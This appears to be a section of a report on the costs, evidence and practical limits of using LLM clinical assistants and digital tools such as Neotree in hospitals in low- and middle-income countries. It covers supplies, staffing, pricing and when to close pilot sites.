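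Rich hospitals can measure results cheaply. Li and colleagues took length of stay from the hospital's administrative records, while the Kenyan team had to telephone each patient twice. For 9,691 patients, that is about 19,400 calls before any repeat attempts, or 1,600 hours at five minutes each. Because research assistants called every day until someone answered, the trial lost contact with only 90 patients. But it had excluded people who could not be contacted by telephone, who may have been among the poorest. A hospital with paper registers needs to budget for this work from the start.

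### Does weaker care leave more room for benefit?

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the same tool might help more in clinics with weaker care than Penda's. The opposing argument is that advice helps little where records are missing, the pharmacy is empty and no hospital can take a referral.

Results from Ruijin support the idea that less experienced staff gain more. In one test, 81 orthopaedic doctors worked through 307 past cases, first alone and a month later with OrthoPilot's answers. Residents improved by 16.5 points, to 72.7 out of 100, and doctors with at least 25 years' experience by 10.6 points, to 76.0. Some of the gain may come from seeing the cases again. A later test on 1,870 complex cases avoided this problem by varying the order. Junior doctors' accuracy in diagnosis on admission rose from 56% to 71%, while accuracy for doctors of all grades together rose from 66% to 78%.

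All of these doctors were qualified or training in the specialty, and they had complete records. The Nigerian health workers studied by Abaluck and colleagues had less training and plenty of room to improve, yet on-site doctors found almost as many errors in their plans after the LLM's advice as before it. Weak baseline care leaves room for an LLM to help, but staff also need to know enough to use its advice well.

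The Kenyan argument is only partly convincing for another reason. Reviewers found many treatment errors at Penda too, but most of its patients recover anyway. How much outcomes can improve depends on how ill the patients are as well as on how good the care is. Outcomes can improve far more in a newborn unit where 18% of babies die than in an outpatient clinic.

Agweyu and colleagues also cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in LMICs occur among people who had already reached the health system. That is a strong reason to improve the quality of care. But poor care can also mean a missing surgeon or an empty oxygen cylinder, and software can correct only a wrong diagnosis.

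Both arguments can be right at once, because the benefit depends on several steps that multiply. Here is an invented example for 1,000 patients.

| | Well-supplied hospital | Badly supplied hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients facing a serious mistake | 20 | 100 |
| Share for whom the assistant gives the right advice | 90% | 70% |
| Share of that advice that staff follow | 60% | 60% |
| Share for whom the treatment is available | 98% | 40% |
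| Patients who receive the right treatment as a result | 11 | 17 |

The badly supplied hospital has five times as many patients who need help, but only about one and a half times as many benefit. For another 25 patients there, staff accept the right advice but cannot carry it out. If the hospital could provide the treatment for 80% of patients, the number who benefit would double to 34 without any change to the software.

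A hospital can estimate each of these figures separately. It can get the first from a review of its own cases, the second by testing the assistant on local cases, and the third, the share of advice that staff follow, from the pilot. It can estimate the last by checking its shelves, operating theatre and ambulances. If that last figure is very low, money spent on supplies will probably do more good than money spent on an assistant.

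Nobody appears to have compared the same assistant in well-supplied and badly supplied hospitals, so how much weight to give each argument remains a matter of judgement. The fall in deaths at Area 25 hospital in Lilongwe fits the argument about supplies, since women there could have a caesarean quickly, but the evidence comes from one hospital without a comparison group.

### Private city clinics and public hospitals

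Health facilities within a poor country can differ as much as facilities in different countries. Agweyu and colleagues warn that results from Penda's private urban clinics may not apply to rural or public facilities. In the Nairobi newborn units that Gathara and colleagues observed, a nurse in a public hospital typically had about six times as many babies as one in a private hospital. With that workload, the public hospital nurse may take an hour to act on an alert that the private hospital nurse can handle in a minute.

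Consultation length differs just as much. The median consultation in the Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes, with or without the assistant. Walusimbi and colleagues estimated that consultations in rural eastern Uganda last five minutes or less. A piece of advice that takes one minute to read would use 9% of the consultation in Nairobi and at least 20% in rural Uganda.

Li and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how much one system's accuracy can vary within a country. They ran OrthoPilot on 6,796 past cases from 60 Chinese hospitals other than Ruijin. Its diagnostic accuracy averaged 73%, compared with 82% at Ruijin, and ranged from 46% to 94% across the 60 hospitals. With an average of 113 cases per hospital, chance explains some of that spread but probably not most of it. Differences in patients and in the completeness of records are likely causes.

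A health ministry that wants to know whether an assistant will work in its public hospitals should include some of them in the first pilot. A successful trial in a private network is a good reason to try the tool elsewhere, but the ministry should use the results from the public hospitals to decide whether to expand it.

### Four cents for the model

In the Kenyan trial, the LLM cost an average of US$0.04 per patient. Antibiotics cost an average of US$0.15 less per patient in the assisted group (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.25), out of a total of nearly US$4. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the saving exceeded the cost of running the model, but note that the full cost of ownership could change this result.

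The saving is less certain than the fee, because the team decided after the trial to analyse spending and compared several categories of medicine without adjusting for the number of comparisons. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients about as often with the tool as without it, so the saving may come from cheaper antibiotics or from patients without a fever. At the lower end of the confidence interval, the saving only just covers the cost of the model.

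The savings may not go to whoever pays for the tool. If patients buy their own medicines, as they often do in private clinics, they keep the US$0.15 saved, while the clinic pays for the LLM and sells less medicine. A public hospital that supplies free medicines would gain because it would spend less on them.

The amounts are also small. For a department with 3,000 patients a month, the model would cost US$120 and the antibiotic saving would be US$450, which leaves US$330 a month, or about US$4,000 a year. That has to cover phones, connections, an EMR, training, engineers, and doctors who check the assistant's errors. It would not pay for even one full-time support worker at the Neotree project's rates.

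### What Neotree cost in three hospitals

In *Development and Pilot Implementation of Neotree, a Digital Quality Improvement Tool*, Haghparast-Bidgoli and colleagues (2023) added up a year's costs of the newborn-care system in Malawi and Zimbabwe. They used expenditure reports, interviews and monthly surveys of how staff spent their time. The figures include the value of hospital staff's time but exclude research costs. They are in US dollars, for 2020 in the two central hospitals and 2021 in Chinhoyi.

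| | Kamuzu Central, Malawi | Sally Mugabe Central, Zimbabwe | Chinhoyi Provincial, Zimbabwe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 23,696 | 40,524 | 32,995 |
| Overheads, such as rent and utilities | 5,019 | 6,413 | 5,109 |
| Web hosting | 6,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Tablets and other equipment | 941 | 1,602 | 1,408 |
| Materials and transport | 1,492 | 3,792 | 2,253 |
| Total for the year | 37,748 | 52,331 | 41,764 |
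| Babies admitted per month | 210 | 298 | 60 |
| Cost per baby admitted | 15 | 15 | 58 |
| Estimated cost per baby at scale | 5 | 4 | 14 |

Neotree is open-source, so none of these costs is a licence fee. A hospital using donated software also pays no licence fee at first, but it still needs people to train new staff, fix tablets and check data, and it may have to pay for the licence when the donation ends. Before accepting a donation, the hospital should get written agreement on the later price and on its right to export its records in a format that other software can read.

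Cost per baby depends mainly on the size of the unit. Chinhoyi's total cost was lower than Sally Mugabe's, but it admitted a fifth as many babies. Haghparast-Bidgoli and colleagues cite two similar tools for antenatal care and childbirth, each piloted in six primary health centres. The pilot in Ghana cost about US$17,000 and the one in Tanzania about US$128,000, each including about two and a half years of preparation. Costs per patient from another country are therefore a poor basis for a budget.

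About four-fifths of the projected fall in cost, to between US$4 and US$14 per baby, comes from ending development work and from assuming that hospital staff will support the system without extra pay. During the pilot, nurses who fixed problems and helped colleagues received an extra US$133 a month in Malawi or a full salary of US$1,550 in Zimbabwe. Only about 7% of the fall comes from sharing managers and servers between hospitals, which is the real economy of scale.

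The projection also leaves out data backup, which it classes as development work. Backup cost US$10,524 at Sally Mugabe, a fifth of that hospital's total, because staff exported files from each tablet by hand, moved them to a laptop and uploaded them to a server. A live system still needs backups, so the saving is real only if the process becomes automatic.

Haghparast-Bidgoli and colleagues could not determine the full cost of developing the earlier versions of the software. They also did not estimate the savings from faster laboratory reporting, which cut the wait for blood culture results from six days to three, or from audits that took hours instead of days. These savings could be considerable.

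Admitting a baby took a median of 27 minutes with Neotree at Kamuzu Central and 26 minutes on paper at a smaller Malawian hospital. Discharge took nine minutes with Neotree and three on paper. At 210 babies a month, the six extra minutes add up to 21 hours of staff time. Part of the difference may be due to sicker babies at the larger hospital, but it is worth trying to shorten the discharge form at any site.

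Remote and local hosting carry different risks. The Malawian team paid about US$550 a month for a remote server and estimated that a server inside the country would have cut total costs by 16%. But a local server brings back the problems of power and repair. Remote hosting, like an LLM supplier's fee, is usually priced in foreign currency, so it becomes more expensive when the local currency falls. Varying the exchange rate by 25% in either direction changed Neotree's estimated costs in Malawi by between −19% and +31%.

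Equipment made up only 2% to 3% of the yearly cost, because the calculation spreads the price of a tablet over its expected life. But a cheap device can stop the whole system when it fails. Doubling the equipment budget to keep spares on the ward would add 2% to 3% to the yearly cost, much less than the cost of nurses going back to paper for weeks while they wait for a repair.

### After the project team leaves

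In the Pakistan maternity pilot, the department still had the paper card when staff stopped using the app, so work could continue as before. The two nurse navigators kept asking fuller questions afterwards. Mustafa and colleagues also report that two of the four users they interviewed had begun to ask about domestic abuse while using the app, and one remembered recording a case.

If much of the benefit comes from asking better questions, a redesigned paper card might provide some of it for the cost of printing. A trial could give one group of staff the app and another the new card. Without that comparison, a hospital could pay every year for software that works no better than the card.

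Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on an assistant may weaken clinicians' own skills. If a hospital loses its funding after three years, its staff could then be less able to work without the assistant than when they started. Tools that ask questions may weaken skills less than tools that supply answers, but neither the Kenyan nor the Pakistani team measured skills afterwards. A yearly test on written cases, taken without the assistant, would be a cheap way to check for a decline.

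Software also needs maintenance after the pilot. Mustafa and colleagues moved their app from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which required testing the new model on old records. They give no usage figures for the period after April 2024, so it is unclear how much the department still relies on the app.

Neotree is an example of continued use. By late 2023, more than 1,000 health workers had used it in the care of over 30,000 babies, and the team was connecting it to Zimbabwe's district and national health information systems. It had research funding and paid support staff throughout, so its use does not yet show that a hospital can run it alone. Unlike a tool that only gives advice, Neotree also provides data that staff use in monthly meetings about deaths and illness, so managers would miss it if it stopped.

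### Choosing sites and closing weak ones

The Neotree figures suggest a simple calculation for choosing sites, in which the cost per patient is roughly the yearly fixed cost divided by the yearly number of patients, plus any fee for the model. At the US$10,150 a year projected for Chinhoyi, the cost per patient would be about US$3 in a ward with 300 admissions a month, US$14 in one with 60, and US$42 in one with 20. Deploying in very small wards makes sense only if they share support staff with a larger hospital nearby.

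Besides being large enough, a good first site has a senior nurse or doctor who wants the tool and will stay for at least a year, reliable power in the rooms where staff will use it, and treatments in stock for the conditions the tool covers. A project that picks only sites like this will overestimate how well the tool works elsewhere, so it should add at least one ordinary site and report that site's results separately.

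Use can vary greatly within one organisation, as it did between Penda's clinics. Where use is low, the project team should first visit to find out why, because a poor connection or an unhelpful manager can often be fixed. In Haifa, use fell by more than half in a month although nearly all the sampled answers were appropriate, so improving the answers may not raise use.

Closing a site is easier if the hospital has agreed on the conditions beforehand. For example, it could review any ward where staff use the assistant for fewer than a third of eligible patients after three months, allow two more months for repairs and retraining, and then end the pilot there if use is still that low. Money and spare tablets can then go to wards that use them. A site with a serious unresolved safety problem should stop at once, however popular the tool is.

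Staff need notice before the system shuts down, and the paper forms have to be back in every room. Someone must print or export the records of current patients, especially pregnant women whose history may exist only on the server. The hospital also has to collect the devices, cancel the accounts, and make sure the supplier deletes the patient data it no longer needs.
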